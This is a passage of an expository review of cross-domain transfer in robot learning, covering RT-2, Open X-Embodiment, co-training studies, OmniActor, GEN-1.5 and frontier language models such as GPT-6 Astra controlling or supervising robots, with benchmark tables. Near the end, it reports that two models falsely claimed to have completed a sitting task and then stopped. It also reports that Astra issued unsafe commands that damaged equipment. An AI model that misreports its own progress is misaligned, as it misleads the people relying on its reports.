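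Evaluators also have to decide for whom a task is difficult. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people but trivial for a calculator, while picking up a wet glass is easy for most people but hard for most robots. If difficulty is measured by how hard tasks are for people, a frontier model that proves new theorems but fails at something an eight-year-old can do would have high capability but reduced generality. Evaluators can include robot tasks on the same scale only if they can say how hard those tasks are compared with proving a theorem.

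## Whether training on many domains improves each of them

Experiments can test directly whether a model's skills depend on one another, whereas correlated test scores are weak evidence of this. Researchers train one model on robot data alone and another on the same data plus, say, captioned photographs, then give both the same robot test.

If training on photographs makes a model better at controlling a robot arm, the model has learned something that both domains use. If it makes no difference, the model may be several specialists stored in one network.

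### Defining transfer gain

Transfer gain is a model's score in a domain after joint training minus its score after training on that domain alone, with data and model size held equal. For domain $d$,

$$G_d=S_d^{\text{joint}}-S_d^{\text{alone}}$$

If a robot model succeeds in 60% of attempts after training on robot data alone and in 66% after joint training, the gain is 6 percentage points. A negative gain means that the other domains interfered.

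Holding data equal can mean fixing the amount from one domain or fixing the total. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 recordings of block stacking and 1,000 of phone use. It could compare a model trained on the stacking recordings with one trained on all 2,000, to find out whether the phone data help with stacking. Or it could compare a model trained on the 1,000 stacking recordings with one trained on 500 of each, to find out how to divide a fixed total between the two domains. The first comparison tests whether training on many domains improves each of them, because the amount of stacking data stays the same.

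Few studies isolate the effect of training on many domains. Adding data usually means more training, so an improvement may come from the extra computation. Researchers also often compare a large new model with a small old one. A proper test requires training the same model again with a domain left out, which is expensive for models of the sizes that interest people most.

A gain of zero from adding other domains is hard to interpret when a model already has plenty of data for the task. After 10,000 demonstrations of opening one drawer, a robot may have nothing left to learn about that drawer from photographs, even if the two domains have a lot in common. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, or on robots with little data of their own, better show whether one domain helps another.

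### What RT-2 learned from the web

Google DeepMind's RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model. To build it, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took vision-language models of up to 55 billion parameters and continued training them on a mixture of web material and demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Like Gato, RT-2 output its movements as tokens.

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials. On tasks from the robot data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. Some instructions, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person wearing glasses, relied on ideas absent from the robot data. The best version of RT-2 averaged more than three times RT-1's success rate on these instructions.

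RT-1 had only 35 million parameters and the largest RT-2 had about 1,600 times as many, so these differences aren't transfer gains. Comparisons between versions of RT-2 are more informative. A version with 5 billion parameters performed very poorly without web pretraining. Among pretrained models of the same size, those whose robot training also included web data handled unfamiliar situations better than those trained further on robot data alone. Brohan and colleagues think the continued web data kept the model from forgetting what it had learned in pretraining.

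Recognition and word meanings carried over from the web data to the robot, but the data did not teach it any new motions. When asked for an improvised hammer, RT-2 could identify a rock as the object to pick up, but it had learned how to grasp from the robot demonstrations.

### What one robot can learn from another

Recordings from other robots contain movements, but the same command can move two arms very differently. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories in *Open X-Embodiment*, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For their experiments, they trained models on data from nine robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

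RT-1-X is RT-1 retrained on the mixture. The network is the same, so comparing the two comes close to measuring transfer gain. On robots with small datasets, RT-1-X beat the laboratories' own models on four of five datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. On robots with large datasets, it did worse than RT-1. The table also includes RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on the mixture.

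| Robot and test site | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, joint training | Transfer gain | RT-2-X, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | −13 | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | −3 | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | −19 | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much varied data. The larger RT-2-X recovered the losses, but it was also pretrained on web data, so its size may not be the only reason.

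A comparison between RT-2 and RT-2-X, both with 55 billion parameters, provides stronger evidence. The researchers tested both models on Google's robot, using tasks whose objects and skills were missing from that robot's own data but present in RT-2-X's training data from another arm, the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of attempts and RT-2-X in 75.8%, a gain of 48.5 points. When the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset from the training mixture, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on that dataset. On unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where RT-2 already did fairly well, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

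Two company projects from 2025 extended this work. Physical Intelligence trained its vision-language-action model π0.5 to do household chores, using data from home robots, other robots and the web. When its researchers left out the data from other robots, the model performed substantially worse in rooms that were not in its training data. Leaving out the web data made little difference to the chores overall but made the model worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on one robot that its training data had shown only on another, including transfers between a two-armed tabletop robot and a humanoid. Both projects' results agree with the earlier findings, but they were reported by the models' developers.

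### Controlled studies from 2026

The most thorough comparison comes from the Toyota Research Institute. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, trained 89 versions of a vision-language-action model. All had to control the same pair of robot arms, for which the researchers had 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks. The baseline trained only on those demonstrations. Other versions also used one or more of these sources:

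- 50 million samples pairing images with text, including descriptions of robot and human movements
- 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 other robot set-ups
- 2,271 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint

The researchers tested the models in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. None of the added data sources made a statistically significant difference on 13 tasks from the training data, but several helped considerably on eight unseen tasks. Image-and-text data and recordings from other robots also made the models better at following instructions and handling changes in lighting, texture and camera position.

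The benefits added up when the researchers combined the useful sources. The resulting model succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at the unseen tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement over the baseline. The tasks were unseen only in a limited sense, because the objects and surroundings did appear in the training data. One task was to put an apple and then a pear on a plate. Another was to place object A on object D after the robot had learned to place A on C and B on D. This second task is a small example of the recombination that Marcus says neural networks do badly.

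The change on familiar tasks was not significant. A large gain would have shown up, but a small one could have been missed. Each model made 650 attempts at these tasks under normal conditions, and if two models both succeed about half the time, chance alone can easily separate their averages by five points.

Data from other robots helped most early in training, before the model specialised in its own arms. Keeping image-and-text data in the later phase helped further, especially with unfamiliar objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that this prevented forgetting, as Brohan and colleagues had proposed for RT-2. They also found that training only on robot data damaged the original model's understanding of images and language, while joint training on the useful sources restored it.

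One of their checks shows how extra computation can look like transfer. The model did better on unseen tasks after they added a preliminary phase in which it learned compressed codes for the motion in videos. The researchers suspected the longer training was responsible, so they added the same phase to a model that already had plenty of data and computation, and the benefit disappeared. The codes did help when robot data were scarce, but less so as robot data increased.

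Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, studied how models adapt to a new robot. They note that adding other robots' data has often improved little on training with the target robot's data alone. They used four tasks in a simulated kitchen, including turning on a tap and moving an object from the counter to the sink. The models trained on three kinds of arm and then had to adapt to a different one with only 50 human demonstrations per task.

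To help the models connect different bodies, the researchers also trained them to predict information that stays much the same across robots. The most useful information was the path the gripper would trace across the camera image. Two arms with different joints can follow the same path to a mug even though their motors need different commands.

With these additional predictions, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other arms often worked as well as 900 from the target robot, which is useful when little data exists for a new robot. But this held only for the two target robots whose grippers appeared in the earlier data. When one of these arms had a gripper absent from that data, it performed much worse than it could with 900 demonstrations from the same robot. All the simulated robots also took commands in the same format, which real robots often don't.

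Other results from 2026 are less favourable to joint training. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that training one model on several robot bodies brought no significant penalty compared with training on each dataset separately. That makes a shared model practical, but it doesn't show that training on one body improved performance on another. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) calls large-scale pretraining across robots "not essential". In its simulated tests, a model with such pretraining opened a laptop in 20% of attempts and lifted a pot in 18%, while a model trained instead on several tasks from the target setting succeeded in 38% and 39%.

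Those tests used tasks from the training data, where Lin and colleagues also found no significant benefit from other robots' data. The better model was trained on several tasks together, so the result favours relevant data over varied data, but doesn't show that a separate model for each task would be best.

### Interference between screens and robots

Joint training can also hurt performance. It made Gato worse at Atari games and RT-1-X worse on robots that had plenty of data. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem from combining robot control with phone use.

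Researchers started with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one version only to operate phone apps and other software from images of the screen, another only to control a simulated robot arm, and a mixed version to do both with a single set of weights. The mixed version did worse than the separate versions on all four tests.

The researchers then compared how the two kinds of data changed the weights during training. The changes pointed in fairly similar directions in the early layers of the network, nearest the input, but diverged in the later layers, nearer the output. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks, which both require a model to interpret an image and an instruction but call for very different actions, such as tapping a screen or turning a robot's wrist.

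The final system, OmniActor, therefore shares the first eight layers and has two copies of the remaining layers, one for screens and one for robots. The table gives success rates, with transfer gains in brackets.

| Test | Trained separately | Fully mixed | OmniActor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 simulated robot tasks | 63.4% | 50.5% (−12.9) | 69.5% (+6.1) |
| Phone use, with each step described | 89.4% | 85.3% (−4.1) | 86.4% (−3.0) |
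| Phone use, with only the goal given | 73.8% | 64.7% (−9.1) | 77.5% (+3.7) |
| Phone tasks that span several apps | 63.0% | 60.8% (−2.2) | 66.0% (+3.0) |

OmniActor stores more parameters than the separate models, so its gains don't strictly meet the definition, although each input passes through only one copy of the later layers. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that shared almost nothing between domains, so it should have matched the robot-only model. Instead, it succeeded in 59.5% of the robot tasks, nearly four percentage points less than that model. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from details of the training and not from conflict between the domains.

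OmniActor combines shared and specialized parts. It gained from sharing its early layers across the two domains, but it needs separate components to produce actions, and someone has to specify whether the task involves a screen or a robot so that it uses the right ones. How much the domains conflict may also depend on the model. The networks in this experiment were small by current standards, and the much larger RT-2-X avoided most of the losses that RT-1-X showed.

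### From operating software to acting in rooms

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) argue in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* that the skills agents use to operate software already carry over to physical surroundings. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. The two Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote programs that display a room or a video on the screen and provide buttons for moving around or selecting objects. They entered a computer-use agent, running on two of Google's Gemini Flash models, in four competitions at a computer vision conference, and changed the programs between competitions but not the agent.

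| Competition and task | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D: find the part of a 3D scan that an action requires, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text: outline objects in a video from a description of their motion | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav: reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | Not given |
| VLNVerse: reach a place described in words | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

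The agent did well for a system that nobody had tuned for these contests, but the programs it used did some of the skilled work. In the video contest, for example, the agent clicked on an object and SAM 3, a specialist vision model, traced its outline through the video. The program for 3D scans contained two specialist models, one of them fine-tuned on the dataset behind the contest. The agent itself interpreted the request, explored, pointed to the right place and checked the result.

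The competitions also can't measure a transfer gain, because there was no version of the same model without computer-use training to compare against. Aggarwal and Welleck credit the agent's performance to skills it learned on software, including precise clicking. Yet when they let the agent send text commands instead of using the mouse and keyboard, its scores changed by no more than four points. Practice with a mouse may therefore matter less than general abilities such as understanding images and planning.

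None of the four contests involved controlling a robot's joints, so the researchers tested that in a smaller experiment with two simulated arms and a gift box. They trained π0.5 and an ordinary vision-language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, on the same 1,000 demonstrations. The ordinary model wrote its movements as text, while π0.5 has a specialized component for producing motion. In 1,000 new attempts, the ordinary model succeeded 56% of the time and π0.5 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

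This result is striking because π0.5 had already been trained extensively on robots. Once both models had 1,000 relevant demonstrations, the earlier training seems to have added little. It might have mattered more with 10 demonstrations, or with a task that the demonstrations didn't cover. Aggarwal and Welleck predict that one model will eventually write code, operate computers and control robots. They acknowledge that humanoids, which have many more motors than a pair of arms, would need a more efficient way to represent movement than plain text.

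### Learning a task from one demonstration

If training on varied physical work gives a model reusable skills, the model should need fewer examples to learn each new task. The robotics company Generalist AI says this happens with its models. In November 2025, it presented GEN-0 as a proof of concept that more pretraining data and computation improve a robot model's later performance, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

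Its successor, GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction data (Remix Reality, *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed*, 2026), nearly 1,000 times as many hours as Lin and colleagues had in demonstrations for their own arms. The company claimed that GEN-1 reached success rates of 99% on certain tasks after roughly one hour of robot data for each new task, compared with about 64% for the previous model (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

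In August 2026 the company made the bolder claim that GEN-1.5 can copy a simple task from one demonstration without retraining. This is in-context learning with movements instead of words. The model's input holds the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. An operator inserts a recording of the task into this input, typically 3 to 12 seconds long, and the model then controls the robot. The recording can come from the robot or from a person using handheld grippers.

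Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports these average success rates:

| Adaptation | Data for the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the weights | One demonstration | 59% over 10 tasks |
| One adjustment of the weights | 1 minute | 66.5% |
| Ten adjustments of the weights | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% over 10 tasks |

The tasks included opening jars, using zips and taking money out of a wallet. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of weight adjustments to learn a new task. Gato's robot arm needed 500 demonstrations and further training to stack blocks in a different colour order. If outsiders can reproduce the GEN-1.5 results, robots have begun to learn from examples in a way that had seemed limited to language models.

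So far, all the performance figures come from the company. Humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* noted that the announcement included no independent validation. The company's fuller account doesn't give the number of attempts behind each average or a success rate for the same 10 tasks without a demonstration. Only a comparison with that rate would show how much the robot learned from the demonstration, because a robot that finds a closed jar between its grippers might try to open it anyway.

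The company says it did not build the test tasks into the pretraining data, but that is weaker than deliberately excluding them. It collected data in homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars, so the data may still include similar tasks. The company compares the rapid learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If that is right, the model has large priors, in Chollet's terms.

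Some of the company's examples are harder to explain as reminders. In one, after five minutes of demonstrations in which a person swept a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot received a dustpan instead of the brush. It lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes from its pretraining data and found nothing that closely resembled this. But it chose which videos to publish, and it gives no success rate for such improvisation.

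Even if the results hold up, they don't establish that training in one domain improves performance in another. GEN-1.5 learned from recordings of physical work in many places, and the company hasn't reported what happens when it leaves out the recordings from one of them. Training the model with and without the factory recordings, then testing both versions on household tasks, would show whether variety helped. Until that comparison is made, it remains possible that the rapid learning came mostly from the quantity of similar movements.

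## General-purpose models against specialist models in robotics

Researchers can also connect a frontier model to a robot without first training the model on robot recordings. If a model built mainly for text, code and images can then do physical work, its skills have transferred to a domain that nobody tuned it for. That would be better evidence of generality than success after robot data was added to the training mixture. Several groups tried this in 2026, with success rates from zero to more than 95%, depending on the model, the task and the harness.

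### Driving the joints or directing a specialist

In July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, described how language models from several companies coped with a robot arm, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, mostly in simulation. The researchers, who carried out the tests for Anthropic, connected the models to the robots in four ways:

- direct control, in which the model chooses every motor force or small movement itself
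- programmatic control, in which it writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands
- reinforcement-learning supervision, in which it sets up the training of a small network and then uses that network
- policy control, in which it gives high-level orders to a specialist network that already knows how to move

In one test, general-purpose models directly controlled a robot arm in simulated kitchen tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and replied with the next small movement. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models generally made more progress before failing than older ones.

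Legged robots were harder. No model got the humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, to stand up from a collapsed position. Three Claude models wrote programs that kept the 12-joint robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds.

These results are a best case, because the researchers paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command. They estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes roughly 83 commands a second. Models that answered without extended reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The delay matters less for an arm bolted to a table, because it won't fall over while waiting for its next command.

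In another arm test, the language models supervised a specialist vision-language-action (VLA) model called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed far more tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly, but none matched MolmoAct working without supervision. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. Supervision helped somewhat on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. The strongest language models had some success on these, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

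Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks also rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a simple tool for placing a cursor on the camera image and looking up the object and distance at that point. Depth maps, which contain similar information spread over the whole image, hardly helped. The model apparently had more trouble locating objects precisely than recognising them.

A few informal runs on a real robot dog showed similar weaknesses. None of the models could complete a loop of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, steered the robot toward a reflection of its target table in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

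### From camera images to gripper targets

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, was far better at controlling an arm directly. The first reports came from small tests. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that Robocurve found strong results on selected real-robot tasks, but used a small set of tasks it had designed itself. The paper also cites the second phase of Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in June, among studies in which frontier models controlled robots directly but with uneven reliability.

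For a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. Its public leaderboard listed 40 specialist models. The researchers set two conditions for the language models: no trained network could stand between the model and the robot, and nobody could tune the model's weights for the test. Each attempt ran as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the task, the current position of both arms and three colour images, one from a head camera and one from each wrist.
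2. The model chooses a target for one or both grippers. It can set a gripper's position, its angles and how far it opens, and whatever the model leaves out stays as it is.
3. Conventional software checks that the arm can reach the target, plans the joint movements and carries them out at 25 commands a second.
4. The harness reports how far the gripper ended up from its target and sends new images.

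To lower the right gripper by 5 centimetres, for example, the model only has to send a new height. But it has to estimate that height from ordinary images, because it receives no depth measurements or object coordinates. It has up to 100 turns per attempt. The harness keeps all the earlier text but only the two latest sets of images, so the model has to write down anything it will need from older images.

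Astra succeeded in 22.48% of its 2,100 attempts, 50 per task. The best specialist, a vision-language-action model called DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.88% with the same harness, so the motion-planning software alone cannot explain Astra's result.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the specialists. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models text from the RoboDojo wiki that described each task and the stages that earn partial credit, but did not rerun the specialists with equivalent text. The wiki text contained no sequence of movements, but nobody has measured how much it helped Astra. Zhang and colleagues also cannot rule out that Astra's training data included material about the benchmark.

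### Where Astra leads and where specialists do

RoboDojo divides its tasks into five groups. The table gives success rates for Astra, DM0.5 and whichever of the 40 specialists did best in each group.

| Task group | Example | Astra | DM0.5 | Best specialist in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Folding clothes | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | Inserting a key | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
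| Long-horizon | Playing tic-tac-toe | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | Imitating a sorting sequence | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open | Picking up a named object | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |
| **Average** | | **22.48%** | **19.34%** | **24.31%** |

Astra has the higher average, but DM0.5 leads in three of the five groups. The average gives every group equal weight, so Astra's overall lead is

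$$\frac{19.55-12.75-11.25-8.77+28.92}{5}=3.14$$

percentage points. Without the Open group, DM0.5 would lead by 23.66% to 20.36%.

The Open tasks depend on instructions in words or images, such as a request to pick up one object from several. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that RoboDojo has no task-specific demonstrations for this group, so a specialist that learned from demonstrations has little relevant training to use. This makes the group the most informative of the five about generality, because it tests whether a system can take on a new task from a description, the ability that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat as the mark of a general system. A factory that needs one precise job done all day would learn more from the Precision group, where Astra fails 96% of the time.

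The last column of the table shows a team of four specialists, with each task group assigned to the specialist that did best in it. The team's average of 24.31% is slightly higher than Astra's. This average overstates how well the team would do in practice, because the specialists were chosen after the results were known, but a collection of narrow systems with a good method for assigning tasks would evidently be competitive.

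The differences are often very large on single tasks. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at a task that involves pushing a T-shaped object, while no specialist exceeded 0.7%. One specialist completed a task with mahjong tiles in 90% of attempts, but Astra never did, although it correctly identified the matching tile in at least one attempt. Astra built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best specialist. In one failure, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

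Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could adapt to a faulty set-up. In eight scenes where it had picked up the right object, they changed something without explaining the change. With every camera image upside down, Astra succeeded in all eight. With the directions of the coordinate axes reversed, it succeeded in four. In one of those four, it noted on its fifth turn that it had confused forward with back, and later corrected its movements. When the researchers shifted every movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres, it succeeded in three. Astra clearly used feedback to correct itself, but ordinary trial and error could account for much of this. No specialist model was given the same test, so the results don't show an advantage for general models.

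### Demonstrations and ten times the steps

People can often copy a task after watching someone do it, and Generalist's GEN-1.5 reportedly does something similar. In the simplest version of their test of this ability, Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration of the same task with the objects in different places. Over 340 matched attempts, Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that did not fit the new scene, or that it could already work out what to do but lacked the precision to do it.

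Cai and colleagues got much better results with a more elaborate method. They let Astra study a benchmark's training demonstrations and write itself a package of notes, sample movements, pictures and small programs. They then froze the package and tested Astra in new scenes, with its weights unchanged. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the package raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The programs helped Astra adapt a stored movement to each new scene, which a single raw demonstration does not do.

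The researchers ran 12 benchmarks covering robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids, household chores and navigation. At the standard step limits, Astra matched or beat the best published result on most of them. The researchers then allowed up to ten times as many steps on all but one benchmark. With the extra steps, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%. It reached 87.3% on a benchmark for dexterous hands and more than 95% on several variants of LIBERO. Berman and colleagues' models had reached at most 5.5% on LIBERO by direct control.

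The 81.9% is not comparable with DM0.5's 19.34%, because the specialists were scored under the standard step limit. It mainly shows how often Astra could recover if failed attempts carried no penalty. Extra steps did not help much when Astra got lost in a long navigation task, and they did not let it undo a spill or retrieve a part from the floor. Astra also could not always tell whether it had finished. In one attempt, it saw a mug's handle overlap a peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table.

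Astra did worst on RoboDojo's Open group, even with ten times the steps. For that group, it had only a package based on the other four groups. Open had been one of its best groups in Zhang and colleagues' test without demonstrations. The packages seem to have added a lot of skill at particular tasks and much less ability to handle new ones. Chollet would attribute much of the improvement to experience with those tasks, just as he would for a specialist.

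### The same model on real robots

Zhang and colleagues started testing Astra on real arms, but stopped because it repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials covering 12 tasks, and one trial was a full success. The sample is too small and selective to give a reliable success rate.

Cai and colleagues ran Astra on eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of arms, wheeled robots and a Unitree G1 humanoid. They gave it no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and sometimes advice about the task. Most trials had a limit of one hour, and an operator kept a hand on the emergency stop. Results depended heavily on the task:

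| Real-world task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with one of the wheeled robots | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The near-perfect result with rigid objects is impressive for a model with no tuning on these robots. The plug results are consistent with the weakness in precise work that Zhang and colleagues had found in simulation.

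In the simulator, Astra had made up for mistakes by taking extra steps, but it could not do this on physical robots. Contact with the table could trigger a protective stop that ended the trial. Both attempts to collect flowers with one wheeled robot ended when its torso overheated. On another robot, the finger joints stalled under load and reached 62 °C.

People also supplied some of the skill. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed to grasp an object in all three attempts. After a person wrote basic grasping routines, it succeeded in three out of three. On the humanoid, existing control software kept the robot upright while Astra sent commands for the arms, hands or direction of travel. This is much easier than driving every joint, which Berman and colleagues had asked their models to do.

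Astra used its cameras in a way that specialist models rarely learn. In a test with two arms, the hand holding a flower blocked its own camera's view of the vase. Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera could see the vase's mouth, then put the flower in. Cai and colleagues explain that people who record demonstrations usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings seldom show a robot moving a camera to get a better view. Astra had used an idle arm in a similar way in RoboDojo, but the prompt there included advice to do so.

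### Ten models on the same tasks

GPT-5.5's failure on RoboDojo did not settle whether Astra was a special case. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases. In 182 of these, drawn from 13 existing benchmarks, the model had to manipulate objects with a simulated robot.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of the manipulation tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 44.0%, and Astra completed 41.8%. The other seven models completed between 9.3% and 24.7%. At least three companies therefore have models with substantial ability in this area. These rates are not comparable with those on RoboDojo because each source benchmark has its own commands, and some offer ready-made skills instead of small movements.

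Which model leads depends on how the tasks are weighted. Opus 5.5 completed seven more of the 182 tasks than Gemini 4 Argon, but 50 of the tasks came from one source, RoboTwin, where Opus completed 23 and Gemini 14. If each of the 13 sources counts equally, Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5%. Mason's welding and cooking robots raised the same problem of how to count tasks.

Models that reasoned well about space did not always succeed at manipulating objects. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered 68.9% of the spatial-reasoning questions correctly, close to Astra's 69.4%, but completed only 9.3% of the manipulation tasks. A model can answer a question about one image and still fail to keep track of the objects it moves.

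This weakness showed in a test where the models had to achieve five goals in a row, with ten sequences for each model. Astra and four others achieved the first goal in seven or eight of their ten sequences, but the number of sequences in which they reached the third goal ranged from zero to seven. Faulty code was only part of the problem. It interrupted 65 sequences across all ten models, which got their code running again in 62 of them but completed only three. Restarting the code did not undo physical errors such as dropping a block.

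None of the models completed any of the eight tasks in which a simulated body had to sit down, but in one case both Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model wrongly reported that they were seated and stopped. The sitting tasks accounted for 63.7% of the tokens that Astra used on unsuccessful planning attempts, partly because they allowed up to 101 rounds of interaction, while several other sources allowed only eight.

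### What the harness contributes

Some of Astra's reported weakness came from the software around it. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) took the harness that Zhang and colleagues had used on RoboDojo and improved it one change at a time, without training any robot policy. Their test set has 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks. Each task is scored from 0 to 100, and many tasks give partial credit for completing some of the stages, so the scores are higher than the success rates.

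| Change, added to those above it | Average score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 29.7 | Not given |
| Keep every image from the attempt | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 20 control steps | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Add compact readings from the robot | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add estimated distances to the images | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let the model calculate positions in code, with no limit on its decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

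The limit of 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds of movement, addressed a fault in the motion-planning software, which occasionally produced a wild swing of the arm. The original harness completed the swing before Astra received another image. With shorter movements and a full history of images, Astra's score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 25.0, close to DM0.5's 24.8. The earlier test therefore understated Astra's precision.

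Astra closed the gripper in the right place more often when a separate network, Depth Pro, estimated distances from the colour images. In a review of 42 attempts, this depth information reduced the number of empty grasps from 41 to 16. The improved system therefore uses a specialist model for vision but not for movement.

The last change combines two improvements, the calculations and the extra decisions, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the final gain. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also found no clear benefit from demonstrations or from a library of skills that Astra wrote for itself. This finding fits Zhang and colleagues' result with single demonstrations better than it fits the large gains from Cai and colleagues' packages.

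Astra's success rate also depends on the form of its commands. In Cai and colleagues' own tests on RoboDojo, which used a different harness, Astra succeeded in 15.56% of attempts when it sent one gripper position at a time. The rate fell to 9.72% when it had to specify joint angles instead. When Astra could choose to send one to four movements at once, the rate rose to 20.00% and it used less than half as many tokens. Always sending four used even fewer tokens but lowered the rate to 11.39%, presumably because Astra could not correct itself between movements.

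Better interfaces can therefore both improve results and reduce costs, but a format that helps in one harness may not help in another. Cai and colleagues got slightly better results when Astra specified a direction and a distance instead of a position. Wang and colleagues saw no such benefit from relative targets. Astra scored 33.9 with them and 34.7 with ordinary positions.

### Whether large models will absorb specialists or direct them

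These results could mean that general-purpose models will take over the specialists' work. GPT-5.5 was almost useless on RoboDojo, but its successor, without robot-specific tuning, had a higher average score than any specialist. The successor's precision improved when engineers fixed the harness, and rival companies have models of similar ability. If later models keep improving at this rate, a separate network for moving a robot arm could become unnecessary, much as separate programs for translation and summarising did once language models could do both.

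The other reading is that large models will direct small ones. Cai and colleagues tested this arrangement on the RoboDojo benchmark by tuning π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, on RoboDojo and then pairing it with Astra.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens used by Astra, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | None |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.83% | 0.4 |
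| Astra checks each movement that π0.5 proposes | 23.61% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra with demonstrations | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| Astra with demonstrations, checking π0.5's movements | 54.17% | 19.3 |

Astra and π0.5 together did better than either model alone, provided that Astra checked the movements before the robot made them. Berman and colleagues, however, had found that every supervisor made MolmoAct worse on familiar tasks. The results probably differ because MolmoAct was far better at those tasks than its supervisors, whereas Astra was already better than π0.5. A general model seems to need considerable physical skill to supervise a specialist well.

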